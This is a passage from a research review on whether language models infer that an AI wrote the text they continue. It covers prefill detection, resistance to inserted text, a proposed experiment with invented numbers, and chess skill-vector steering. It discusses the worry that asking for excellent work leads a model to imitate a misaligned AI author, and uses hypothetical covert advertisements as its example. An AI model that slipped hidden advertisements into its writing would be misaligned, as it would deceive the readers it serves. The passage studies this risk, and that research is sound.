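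To test for a causal link, they steered the post-trained model's internal states. Steering toward states typical of surprising tokens raised the entropy of its output, and steering toward states typical of unsurprising tokens lowered it. Steering toward states typical of high or low entropy had almost no effect: over a range of 0.93 nats, it moved the actual entropy by 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. The information about surprise in the model's states therefore influenced its output, but the information about its own confidence had little effect.

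The low-temperature result matters for measuring author belief because it occurs in a base model and requires no concept of an author. One could describe it as an inference that the author writes predictably, which an ideal predictor would make, but that inference would apply equally to a chatbot, a contract and a nursery rhyme. If polishing a text makes it more predictable, then polishing could lower a model's entropy without raising the model's estimate of the probability that an AI wrote the text. Researchers who use entropy as evidence about the author therefore need to compare texts that are equally surprising to the model.

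### Text that doesn't fit the plan

Post-trained models seem to choose a reply's topic before writing its first word. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each of eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For all eight, the post-trained Llama's most common topic came up more often than the base model's did, and the post-trained model named fewer topics overall.

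They then started the reply themselves, a technique called prefilling. The words "Haggis is" came from the model's own reply to a request to describe haggis. The post-trained model continued them with lower entropy when they followed that request than when they followed the open request for a food. This pattern held in all eight domains, although the model had generated the opening words in both cases. So its confidence depended on whether the words fitted the request, as well as on who had written them. The pattern reversed in the base model, perhaps because the opening words narrowed down a topic that the open request had left unspecified.

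The post-trained Llama could also report prefilled text when asked. G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance that someone had written the beginning of its reply, and asked for its verdict after it answered. In the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

To find out what the verdict relied on, the researchers changed the model's stored record of the user's request, which later tokens draw on. They replaced the record for "Think of a food" with the one for "Describe haggis" and left the reply unchanged. The prefilled haggis text then matched the stored request, and the probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had written the whole reply itself, the same replacement made it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight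 domains, but the researchers had to try different starting points for the replacement, and starting at the first token worked in only five.

The exchange still worked when it was made after the reply was complete, just before the verdict. So the model compared the reply with the request only when it had to report on the reply. G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the exchange into a part along the model's representations of entropy and surprise and a remainder. The first part did not change the verdict, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. A model's lower entropy on its own text and its stated verdict therefore come from different mechanisms. This would explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found almost no relation between perplexity and a model's claims of authorship.

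*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a similar check in Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey prefilled the model's reply with an unrelated word, "bread", and in the next turn the model called the word an accident. He then repeated the conversation but added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations before the prefilled word. This time the model accepted the word as intentional. The layer where changes affected this check most was earlier than for the other forms of introspection he tested. He stresses that introspection still fails most of the time.

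In both experiments, a model can detect the insertion by comparing the text with what it was about to write. It can make this comparison only for its own replies in the current conversation. When somebody pastes an essay into the prompt, the model has no earlier plan to compare it with, so prefill detection is weak evidence of how the model estimates the author of other texts.

### Resisting inserted text

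Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied how models react to inserted text without being asked who wrote it. They collected simple choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer under seven wordings. Then they inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice, which they call resistance. In a separate follow-up, they asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its text.

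When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and it never flagged unaltered text. With inserted reasoning, it returned to its usual choice in 48.6% of cases. Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. When the insertion was at the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but still went along with it in 28% of cases. When the insertion was in an earlier turn, it resisted without flagging it in 28% of cases.

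A foreign style mainly affected detection, while an unusual preference mainly affected resistance, so resistance is a doubtful sign that a model has recognised the author. A model that consistently favours indie games may return to them after any argument for blockbusters, including one it wrote itself.

Detection has its own confounds. In a test with long programming sessions, the software that replayed the transcripts added hidden formatting tags, which Opus 4.5 cited as a reason for disowning the text. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of the successful sessions it had produced. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a session as their own when the task had succeeded. This preference resembles the quality cue that St. Amand and colleagues found in explicit self-recognition, and it could make a model's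 answers vary with a text's quality even when the author stays the same.

### Recognising a character

Instructions can make a post-trained model write as different characters, so its "own" text varies. When G. and Lindsey told all five models to be pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text, and the same was true when the models were told to be scientists. They also had Llama write as eight characters and then process each text in the role of each character. Entropy was lower when the roles matched, and lowest when both roles were the default Assistant. The base model showed the same pattern much more weakly.

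G. connected these differences in entropy with explicit claims of authorship. If Llama's average entropy on a pirate's summary is 0.9 nats in the role of the Assistant and 0.4 nats in the role of the pirate, the gap is 0.5 nats. Across 22 characters, the Assistant tended to claim to have written a character's summaries less often when this gap was larger (a correlation of −0.81).

Low entropy on a text is not enough to make a character claim authorship. Llama had very low entropy on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence but almost never claimed to have written them.

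For characters far from the Assistant, such as the dragon and Shakespeare, the best predictor of their claims was how much lower the character's entropy on a text was than the Assistant's. G. also tried 22 other characters in place of the Assistant in this comparison. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was still among the three best baselines. G. suggests that the model compares two explanations of a text, its current character and the Assistant, much as the header method compares an AI author with a human one. G. calls this speculative, and the evidence for it is correlational. A rule based on these comparisons predicted the claims of characters it had not been fitted to with a correlation of only 0.47.

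Steering gave stronger but stranger results. When G. pushed Llama's early layers along a direction associated with low entropy, the model claimed to have written essentially every summary, including those by people. Pushing the other way made it disclaim nearly all of them. This worked when G. steered only the tokens before the summary. Steering only the summary's tokens, in either direction, made the model disclaim its own text and never made it claim human text. Whether the model claims a text thus seems to depend on the preceding context as well as the text itself.

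A last experiment comes closer to showing a model revise its estimate of who is writing. G. had Llama answer a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. He measured the surprise of each answer under the original role and under a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high under the plain instruction. By the 80th token, the difference had narrowed considerably. The model had adapted to the character's voice from the text alone, without being asked about the author. However, it could have picked up the vocabulary without representing a character.

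## Does asking for better work shift the imagined author toward an AI?

No published study appears to have varied the quality a prompt requests and measured how the model's belief about the author changes. Laubrock and Desai and colleagues had models judge finished texts. Hubinger and colleagues, who raised the concern, reported a transcript in which nobody had asked for a good article. The experiment would not be hard to run. The design here is a proposal, and its numbers are invented, but several published studies bear on how the experiment might turn out.

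### A ladder of requests

The task should have nothing to do with computers. It could be a 600-word essay on whether a town should close its centre to cars. For a base model, the request has to take the form of a heading that describes the essay below it. Researchers would keep the heading the same except for one phrase:

- a rough first draft
- a competent essay
- the essay that won first prize in a national competition
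- an essay better than any person has ever written

A post-trained model would get the same phrases as instructions. The experiment then has four steps.

1. Sample several hundred essays at each level from a base model and from its post-trained version. The temperature should be 1, so that each kind of essay turns up as often as the model's probabilities imply.
2. Have the model complete an attribution line twice, once directly under the heading and once after the essay, and compute the log-odds of an AI author each time.
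3. Remove the headings, shuffle the essays and run AI-text detectors on them.
4. Count the essays whose author mentions being an AI, although nothing in the prompt raised the subject.

Directly under the heading, the model has only the request as evidence, so a shift that appears only after the essay comes from the 600 words the model has written. If the line offers a choice between "human" and "AI", researchers also need a minimum for the combined probability of the two answers. Laubrock left a condition out of his statistical comparisons when that total was below 30%.

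The detectors may not help, because an AI wrote every essay in this experiment. A perfect detector would flag all of them, whichever author the model was imitating, and the best detectors are close to perfect. Desai and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. A detector is useful here only if it responds differently when the model imitates a person than when it imitates an AI, and researchers would have to check that first.

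Counting mentions of being an AI avoids that problem but misses most cases. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced where chatbots' stock statements about themselves come from, using two families of small models with public training data. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but frequent in the fine-tuning dialogues. A base model might therefore predict an AI author and still never write such a sentence. Even an explicit instruction may not produce one. When a post-trained OLMo 2 model was told to write a diary as a fictional AI, only 12 of 25 entries had AI-style content, and when it was told to write its own diary, it described an ordinary human day. Šekrst also found that post-trained models lost most of their trained self-description when the prompt lacked the usual chat markers, so the prompt format has to stay the same at every level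 of the ladder.

### From marker rates to a share of AI authors

Detector verdicts and mentions of being an AI are both markers, properties that an essay either has or lacks. Researchers can use a marker's frequency to estimate the model's belief about the author only if they know how often the marker appears under each kind of author. They can measure this by having the same model write two reference sets, one under headings that name a human author and one under headings that name an AI.

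Suppose the marker appears in 60% of the AI-labelled essays and 10% of the human-labelled ones. If the unlabelled essays are a mixture of the two kinds, then

observed rate = AI share × 0.60 + (1 − AI share) × 0.10

and therefore

AI share = (observed rate − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate)

When the model writes rough drafts, the marker appears in 15% of essays, which gives an AI share of 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. At the top of the ladder, the marker appears in 35% of essays, which gives an AI share of 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50. The odds of an AI author therefore rise from 1:9 to 1:1, and the log-odds rise by 2.20 nats.

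But this calculation uses the same reference rates at both levels. Suppose polish alone makes the marker more common, so that 25% of human-labelled essays have it when the heading describes the work as superhuman. The AI share at the top level is then (0.35 − 0.25) / (0.60 − 0.25) = 0.29, and the shift shrinks to 1.28 nats. If the human rate had risen to 35%, the AI share would be zero, and the whole apparent shift would come from imagined human authors who write well.

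The AI rate can change as well, and this can hide a real shift. Suppose superhuman AI authors have the marker in only 30% of essays while the human rate stays at 10%. An observed rate of 20% means an AI share of 0.50, but using the old AI rate of 60% would give an estimate of 0.20. Researchers therefore have to collect both reference sets again at every level of polish.

This makes the experiment larger, and the estimates are not very precise. With 400 essays in each of the three sets, the 95% interval around the share of 0.29 runs from about 0.12 to 0.45. The interval gets much wider as the two reference rates get closer together. If they differed by 10 percentage points instead of 35, the same precision would require roughly a dozen times as many essays.

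The method also assumes that a model writes the same way whether a heading says the author is human or the model infers this without a label. That may be false, because people rarely announce that they are human. Ordinary names and occupations ("by Maria Keller, retired teacher") would be more natural labels than "written by a human". Repeating the calculation with several unrelated markers would help test the assumption. If one marker gives an AI share of 0.3 and another gives 0.8, at least one set of labels is changing the text in a way unrelated to the imagined author.

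In post-trained models, the two reference sets may hardly differ, because the text sounds like the assistant under any label. The denominator is then close to zero and the estimate is unusable. These models also assign a high probability to an AI author from the start, and G. found that Llama moved away from the Assistant only as text in another voice accumulated.

### Other things that change with the request

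Asking for a better essay changes more than its quality, and several of the other changes could move the measures by themselves.

Formal style is the most likely cause of a shift toward an AI, since most of the small post-trained models that Laubrock tested treated long words and dense sentences as signs of an AI. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports a different stereotype among human readers, who tended to attribute more grammatical text to humans even though the human text was less grammatical than the models'. Training data contains the opinions of such readers, so a model could have learned either association. To separate style from quality, researchers can request a formal but mediocre council memo and an excellent, plainly worded letter to the local paper. If the memo raises the AI share and the letter doesn't, formality is responsible.

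Genre is harder to hold constant, since "competent" may suggest a school exercise and "prize-winning" a literary essay. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT varied its style less between registers than people did and preferred nouns to verbs. But in Laubrock's group chats, the AI messages had more verbs than the students'. A marker that indicates AI authorship in encyclopedia entries may therefore indicate a human author in a chat. Keeping the opening sentence the same would hold the genre steadier, and researchers should repeat the whole ladder in several genres, with separate reference sets for each.

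The topic is easier to control, by excluding any subject related to AI. Including one AI topic as a comparison would help show how much the topic adds to the shift.

A heading can also imply a date. One that describes an essay as better than any person has ever written suggests a future date, when AI authors are more common, so the implied date could raise the AI share. Stating the date in every heading, and running the ladder with both 2015 and 2026, would address this. It would also test whether the measure tracks a belief at all. Hardly any AI could write a passable essay in 2015, so under that date a good predictor should keep the AI share low and put more probability on other explanations for an extravagant heading.

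Desai and colleagues tested whether dates affect how models judge finished texts. They changed every year in 190 documents to 2026 and asked again who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas. The three strong models they tested this way changed at most four verdicts on either question, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 29 verdicts on the ideas to "AI" and one to "human". Dates might have more influence in the ladder experiment, where the model sees little else before it starts writing.

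Words such as "flawless", "engaging" and "professional" are common in prompts that people write for chatbots. A base model that has seen such prompts online may expect a chatbot's reply to come next, whatever the words mean. Researchers can test this with two prompts, one that describes quality through its consequences ("readers still quote this essay decades later") and one that uses typical chatbot phrasing but asks for nothing special ("Write a comprehensive, engaging 600-word essay"). If the second prompt shifts the imagined author toward an AI as much as the first does, the model is reacting to the phrasing.

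Pythia, an older base model, provides another control. It was trained on the Pile, which, as Šekrst notes, predates the wide availability of assistant transcripts, whereas OLMo 2's pretraining text includes them. Pythia probably had little chance to associate "flawless" with chatbot prompts, so a shift in Pythia would need another explanation. The absence of a shift would be hard to interpret, because Pythia was also trained on far less text by capable AI systems.

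### Like a chatbot, or beyond a human?

A higher AI share could reflect either of two beliefs. The one that fits the feared shift is that no person could have written what the heading describes. But the model may instead have learned that smooth, orderly and somewhat bland essays often come from today's chatbots.

The two beliefs should produce different curves along the ladder. If the model relies on an association with chatbots, the shift toward an AI author should be strongest where chatbots are most common, perhaps around "competent", and weaker for prize-winning work. If it infers an AI author from human limits, the shift should be small until the last step, because people do win essay prizes.

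Researchers can also estimate the two kinds of AI separately by adding a third reference set, with headings that name a superhuman AI. This requires a second marker, because one marker cannot separate chatbots, superhuman AIs and people. Suppose stock chatbot phrases appear in 60% of chatbot-labelled essays and 10% of the other two sets, while arguments that no expert recognises but that hold up when checked appear in 50% of essays labelled as superhuman and 5% of the others. If the unlabelled essays have rates of 30% and 14%, the shares are 0.40 for chatbots, 0.20 for superhuman AIs and 0.40 for people.

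The superhuman reference set might be useless, because a model can't write an argument beyond its own ability. It may instead write in the style of superintelligent computers in science fiction. That would still show how the model predicts such an author would write, but the marker would have to be a feature of that style.

An essay is also a poor example of superhuman work, since readers disagree about what would count as superhuman. The ladder should include tasks with clearer limits, such as finding a chess move no grandmaster has found. It should also include tasks that people still do better than machines, for the same reason that Hubinger and colleagues proposed comparing experts and amateurs.

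### Crossing the request with the text

Researchers can test whether a model responds to a promise of quality or to quality itself by varying the two independently. They take a plain and a superb version of an opening paragraph, both written by people, and put each under a modest heading and an extravagant one. Then they read the attribution line the model predicts after the paragraph.

Suppose the log-odds of an AI author are −2.2 for the plain paragraph under the modest heading, −1.1 for the superb paragraph under the same heading, and −1.9 for the plain paragraph under the extravagant heading. The superb text then adds 1.1 nats and the extravagant heading adds 0.3. If the two were independent evidence, the log-odds for the superb paragraph under the extravagant heading would be −0.8. They probably aren't independent, because a heading that promises the best essay ever written, above a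 dull paragraph, suggests a boast or a joke, and either suggests a human author.

Separating the effect of the request from the effect of the text's quality is especially important for post-trained models. St. Amand and colleagues found that these models tend to identify themselves as the source of text they rate highly, and Bai and colleagues found that they tend to attribute it to well-known AI families. Either tendency could raise the log-odds of AI authorship after an excellent paragraph, even if the request had no effect.

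People, not an AI, should polish the superb paragraph. Most research on polished text has used AI systems to do the polishing, so its results are hard to apply here.

### When an AI does the polishing

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five language models polish 300 texts that people had written before chatbots were widespread. The edits ranged from "extremely minor" to "major", and the researchers discarded versions whose meaning had changed too much. They ran 12 AI-text detectors on the rest. GLTR, which relies on statistics of word choice, flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts but 40.9% of those in which GPT-4o had made extremely minor changes.

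Heavier polishing often made little difference to how many texts were flagged. A detector based on RoBERTa, a small language model, flagged 47.7% of texts with minor changes and 52.0% of those with major ones. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the polisher was told to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it was told to change 75%. If these detectors were responding to polish itself, more polish should have had more effect. It also mattered which model did the polishing. Detectors flagged about 45% of texts after extremely minor changes by Llama 2, an old and weak model, but between 25% and 32% after equally minor changes by newer models. This suggests that the detectors were picking up traces of particular models more than quality.

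*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports a similar problem when language models are the judges. DeepSeek 3.1's score on human articles fell by 9% after Llama 3 70B polished them at a 10% setting, and by 25% at a 25% setting.

Whether these verdicts are errors depends on how AI authorship is defined, since an AI did work on the texts. Desai and colleagues count prose as AI prose whenever a language model has edited it, even though the lightest edits in one of their sources changed a median of 2% of the words. By that standard, the six leading closed models in their sample correctly judged 77% to 81% of texts with human ideas and AI prose. Such texts don't clearly belong to either side of a two-way mixture. Researchers who run the ladder experiment would have to assign them to one side or add a reference set labelled "written by a person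 and polished with AI".

An AI-polished text may not be a midpoint between a human text and an AI text. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human texts, AI-generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited texts on 14 measures of style. Compared with human texts, generated texts had a vocabulary about two standard deviations more varied and word frequencies about one standard deviation more even. (The researchers call the second measure entropy, but it describes the words in a finished text, not a model's predictions.) Editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied and word frequencies a little less even. Its largest effect was to lower the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs, but this measure did little to distinguish generated text from human text.

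A classifier that used only these measures separated edited from generated text with an AUC of 98%, but edited from human text with an AUC of only 80%. Shan and colleagues also found that a three-way classifier mistook edited text for human text far more often than for generated text. The ladder experiment needs markers that distinguish an AI author from a human one, but a measure that mainly detects editing could rise along the ladder simply because the essays read as if somebody had revised them.

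At least one detector can apparently tell AI involvement from ordinary revision. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a program that scores each word of a text for AI editing. The total score rose after further AI editing, fell when people revised AI-generated text, and barely changed when people edited human text. The last result is the most relevant to displayed quality, because human editing may change a text's quality without involving AI. However, this program was trained to detect AI editing, and a general language model may not have learned the same distinction.

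The studies of polished text matter mainly for what they imply about a predictor's training data. If people increasingly have an AI polish their writing, polish becomes evidence that an AI was involved. A predictor that assigns more probability to an AI author after a polished page may then be right, without modeling the author as superhuman.

### Asking for quality in the instruction

Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *How You Prompt Matters!*, came closer to varying the quality requested in the prompt, although they were studying detectors rather than a model's beliefs. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write student essays under a plain instruction and under 11 versions that each added one demand, such as correct grammar, logical organisation or persuasiveness. They measured how well three detectors distinguished these essays from human ones.

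The demands mostly made detection harder, lowering F1 scores by up to 40.3 points. The human essays stayed the same, so the losses came from AI essays that the detectors missed. The demands for "professional-level vocabulary" and for varied words and sentences had the largest effects. On GPT-4's essays, one detector's score under the vocabulary demand differed from its average over all the instructions by 34 points, compared with 4 points for persuasiveness.

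When asked for better writing, the model produced essays that the detectors more often classified as human. This may be because the detectors had learned what ordinary chatbot essays look like, and the added demands produced something different. This explanation is simpler than a shift in the imagined author toward a human. In the mixture estimate, the AI rate fell, and old reference sets hide a shift when that happens.

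Koike and colleagues repeated the experiment with davinci-002, a base model, and the demands had almost no effect on the detectors' scores. The scores varied by 0.3 to 1.4 points between instructions, versus 0.2 to 1.1 points between repeated samples from the same instruction. But the base model's essays met the added demand only 49% of the time, compared with 87% for ChatGPT and GPT-4. A flat result in the ladder experiment could likewise occur because the model often fails to write the better essay requested. Independent readers should therefore rate the essays without seeing the headings, to check whether the request changed their quality.

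### How models rate human and AI labels

The remaining evidence concerns the reverse effect, that of a text's supposed author on its judged quality. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used 30 passages from an English translation of *Exercises in Style*, Raymond Queneau's 1947 retelling of one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote a counterpart to each passage. People and 13 language models then chose which of the two better matched the intended style. They saw the pairs with no authorship labels, correct labels or swapped labels. In a second study, 14 models each wrote passages and judged those of all 14. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI-written passage.

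| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

Without labels, the 13 models had no preference between the AI and human passages. They chose the same AI passages 34.3 percentage points more often when those passages were labeled as human instead of AI, two and a half times the change in people. All 13 preferred text with a human label. The original labels also named GPT-4 and Queneau, so Queneau's famous name could have caused the effect. But the pattern was about as strong with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human".

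These models associate good writing with people. If the association also works in reverse, asking for excellent prose should make a human author more likely. The models chose an AI passage 64.1% of the time when it was labelled human and 29.8% when it was labelled AI, which allows a rough estimate of the size of this effect. If a coherent judge initially considered both labels equally likely, learning that the passage was chosen would multiply its odds for the human label by about 2.15, a shift of 0.77 nats away from an AI author.

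Imran and colleagues showed that models don't reverse their probabilities so neatly, and judging a passage is a different task from continuing one. The judges were post-trained models, whose training may have taught them that people prefer human art. The experiment also tested literary style, where human prestige is high. It included no work beyond human ability, so the result applies at most to the prize-winning level of the ladder.

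A language model is a poor detector of authorship if it can see the heading. One of Queneau's styles bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. The models chose that version in 29% of trials when it was labeled as AI-written and in 64% when it was labeled as human-written, while people chose it less often under the human label. If labels can outweigh a rule that anyone can check by counting letters, a heading such as "prize-winning" could also affect a model's judgment of who wrote an essay.

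### Results for and against the worry

The explanations for a shift make different predictions, so the controls can distinguish between them. The table shows the expected change in the AI share relative to a plain request for a competent essay.

| Request | Inference from human limits | Association with chatbots | Formal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-winning essay in plain words | Little change | Little change or a fall | Little change |
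| Formal but mediocre memo | Little change | Possibly a rise | Rise |
| Typical chatbot phrasing, ordinary quality | Little change | Rise | Little change |
| Beyond human ability, in plain words, dated 2026 | Rise | Little change | Little change |
| The same, dated 2015 | Much smaller rise | Little change | Little change |

The worry would gain support if a base model's AI share rose mainly at the last step of the ladder, and did so under several wordings, in several genres, and with new reference sets at each level. The attribution line directly under the heading should also shift toward an AI. The evidence would be stronger if the rise came earliest in tasks where machines already outperform people and was larger in newer base models. A rise only in post-trained models would be much weaker evidence.

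If the probability of an AI author rises when the prompt asks for "competent" work, then levels off or falls when it asks for better work, that would suggest a stereotype of chatbots. The stereotype might still affect the output, for instance by making it blander, but the result wouldn't show that asking for superhuman work makes the imagined author superhuman.

If asking for better work left the AI share unchanged, this would count against the worry only if the measure had been shown to work. The AI share would have to respond to explicit labels and to the date, readers would have to confirm that the request had changed the essays, and the interval around the estimate would have to be narrow. The clearest evidence against the worry would be a base model that, given an impossible request, predicts a boastful student, a hoax or a novel, with the AI share no higher than for a competent essay.

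## Does the measured belief steer what the model writes next?

A model may become more likely to name an AI in an attribution line directly under a heading even if the essay below it would have come out the same. The worry is justified only if the requested quality changes the model's belief about the author and that change in belief changes the continuation. The ladder of requests tests the first link. The second can fail because a network may carry information that has no effect on its output. Laubrock's probes recovered authorship from models that answered wrongly when he asked them, and the same information might also have no effect on a continuation.

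A request for quality can also change the text directly, regardless of who the model believes the author is. So if both the text and the model's belief about the author change, the belief may not have affected the text.

### Separating the belief from the request

Statisticians call this a question of mediation: how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate variable? Answering it takes two experiments.

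1. Hold the author belief fixed and vary the request. Researchers can put the same byline under both headings, or steer the model's internal states until its estimate of the author matches the one under the plain heading. Any change that remains in the text has bypassed the belief.
2. Hold the request fixed and vary the belief, by changing the byline or by steering.

Suppose that, in the first invented example, the model gives an AI author a probability of 10% under a plain heading and 50% under an extravagant one. Under the plain heading, covert advertisements appear in 20% of AI-labelled essays and 1% of human-labelled ones. Under the extravagant heading, these rates are 24% and 2%. The table gives the share of essays with an advertisement.

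| Heading | Belief in an AI author held at 10% | Belief in an AI author held at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| Extravagant | 4.2% | 13.0% |

The full effect of the extravagant heading is a rise from 2.9% to 13.0%, or 10.1 percentage points. The heading alone adds 1.3 points and the belief alone adds 7.6. The other 1.2 points arise because the belief matters slightly more under the extravagant heading.

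Only the conditions that gave 2.9% and 13.0% occur without intervention, so researchers have to create the other two with a byline or by steering. Both methods can fail. A byline may not change the model's belief as intended. For example, "by Maria Keller, retired teacher" above a promised proof of a famous conjecture suggests a hoax. Steering may change more than the belief about the author, as happened with the self-authorship vector, which also tracked a cheerful tone. Random vectors of the same size are a useful control. The belief may also drift back as the essay gets longer.

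### A chess model that uses its estimate of the player

The clearest known case of a model both representing and using a property of the author comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two language models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character. The strings didn't include the players' ratings, so a model could estimate a player's skill only from the moves.

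Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players with an Elo rating below 1550 from those above 2050, using the models' states between turns 25 and 35. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model. A probe on the same network with random weights reached 69.3%, which is a fairer baseline than 50% because the moves reveal something about skill.

He then averaged the model's states over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a skill vector. He added or subtracted this vector while the models played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level, about 1300 Elo. The table gives the win rates, with a draw counting as half a win.

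| Model and starting position | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The losses after subtracting the vector are weak evidence by themselves, since almost any damage to a network would make it lose more games. But Karvonen kept the changes small enough that over 98% of moves stayed legal, and damage doesn't explain why adding the vector improved play.

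The games with random openings come closest to an experiment on how the quality of earlier moves affects later ones. Twenty random moves look like terrible players' moves, and the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill. A good predictor should then assign more probability to bad moves, and both models played much worse. Adding the skill vector brought the larger model about halfway back to its usual win rate. Karvonen suggests that the models had been predicting weak players' moves and that the vector restored some of their ability.

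This comes close to showing the full chain, in which poor play lowers the model's estimate of the player's skill and the lower estimate worsens the model's next moves. It is not a complete mediation test, though. Random moves also lead to unfamiliar positions, some already lost, and strong and weak players reach different kinds of position, so the vector may encode more than skill.

From the standard position, adding the vector helped only slightly. Karvonen attributes this to the average player in the training data being rated 1690, already above the model's own ability. Predicting a stronger player doesn't help if the network can't find that player's moves. A language model would face the same limit when predicting what a superhuman essayist would write.

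### Decodable information that the model ignores

No later study appears to have repeated Karvonen's skill intervention on another model. The nearest follow-up uses the chess network introduced in *Maia-2* (2024), which takes the players' ratings as input and predicts the move a person of a given rating would make. In one puzzle, the probability the network gave to the best move rose from 0.22 to 0.45 as the stated rating rose from 1100 to 1900.

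In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside the network when it plays like a novice. They collected over a million positions in which it blundered at the lowest stated rating but chose the best move at high ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a given piece is under threat. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the stated rating. Yet when that rating was below the level at which the network found the best move, 93.7% of its moves failed to deal with the relevant concept, for example by leaving a threatened piece where it was.

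The information was therefore present but had little influence on the move. Retraining only the final layer, which turns internal states into moves, raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. A final layer trained only on states from the highest rating still reached 80.0%. In a separate experiment, Jiao and colleagues amplified the features most associated with the relevant concept, and the share rose to 42.7%. Amplifying randomly chosen features gave 16.3%.

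Jiao and colleagues caution that the retraining shows what someone can recover from the network's states, which may differ from how the network itself adapts to a rating. They also don't claim that language models work the same way. Their results are still a reason for caution about probes, because at a low rating the network used the rating and largely ignored the threat, even though a probe could decode the threat well. An author belief might likewise influence the text under one request and not another, so researchers have to test it under the requests they care about.

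### How prose differs from chess

In chess, a single number measures a player's skill, researchers can check it against thousands of game results, and an engine can grade every move. Writers have no comparable rating, and readers disagree about the quality of prose. Karvonen notes that chess lacks the ambiguity of natural language.

Skill is also clearly useful to a chess predictor because it affects almost every move. Whether an author is human may matter much less for predicting the next word, especially once the topic and style are clear. A skill vector also changes how well a model plays, whereas the worry about AI authors concerns what they want. A chess experiment closer to that worry would include players with different aims, such as some who lose on purpose, and test whether stronger play led the model to expect those aims.

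### The value of knowing the author, in bits

In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* (2025), Gwern Branwen proposed a different way to test whether a model uses what it infers about an author. The method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a long list of features, most of them zero. Researchers would run several texts by one author, on different topics, through the model and treat the features that stay active in all of them as the author's persona. They would then impose one author's persona on the model while it predicts another author's text, and measure how much worse the prediction becomes.

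The result is in bits per character, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss, or 0.69 nats. Gwern gives 0.01 bits per character as a hypothetical result. He would then tell the model facts about the real author and see how much of the loss disappears. If the loss were 0.04 bits per character and the words "written by an AI" removed 0.01, that label would account for a quarter of the loss.

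To test whether the distinction between human and AI authors affects a model's predictions, researchers could force a typical human persona on the model while it predicts an AI's text. If the predictions barely worsen, the distinction does little to help the model predict that text, even if a probe can decode it accurately.

A model predicts text less well when it assumes the wrong author than when it doesn't know the author. Suppose that AIs and people write equally many texts, and that AIs end half of their paragraphs with a summary and people end one in eight that way. The table gives the model's average surprise, in bits, at finding out whether a paragraph ends with a summary.

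| Actual author | Model assumes the right author | Model has no information | Model assumes the wrong author |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| Human | 0.54 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

On average, the wrong author adds 0.53 bits of prediction loss per paragraph, while missing information about the author adds only 0.12. Gwern's comparison would therefore overstate the value of inferring the author about fourfold here. A persona averaged over many authors would be a fairer baseline. Researchers should also force the correct persona on the model as a control, because any intervention of this size may disturb its predictions.

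A small result wouldn't rule out danger either. In the covert-advertisement example under the plain heading, a model that wrongly treats the author as human gives a 1% probability to an advertisement, when 20% of essays contain one. This error raises the average loss by 0.62 bits per essay, or about 0.0002 bits per character if the essay has 3,000 characters. Rare but harmful content hardly affects the average, so researchers have to count it separately.

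### From an AI author to a misaligned one

The worry applies only if the imagined AI is also misaligned, and the probability a predictor assigns to that depends on what its training text contained about AIs.

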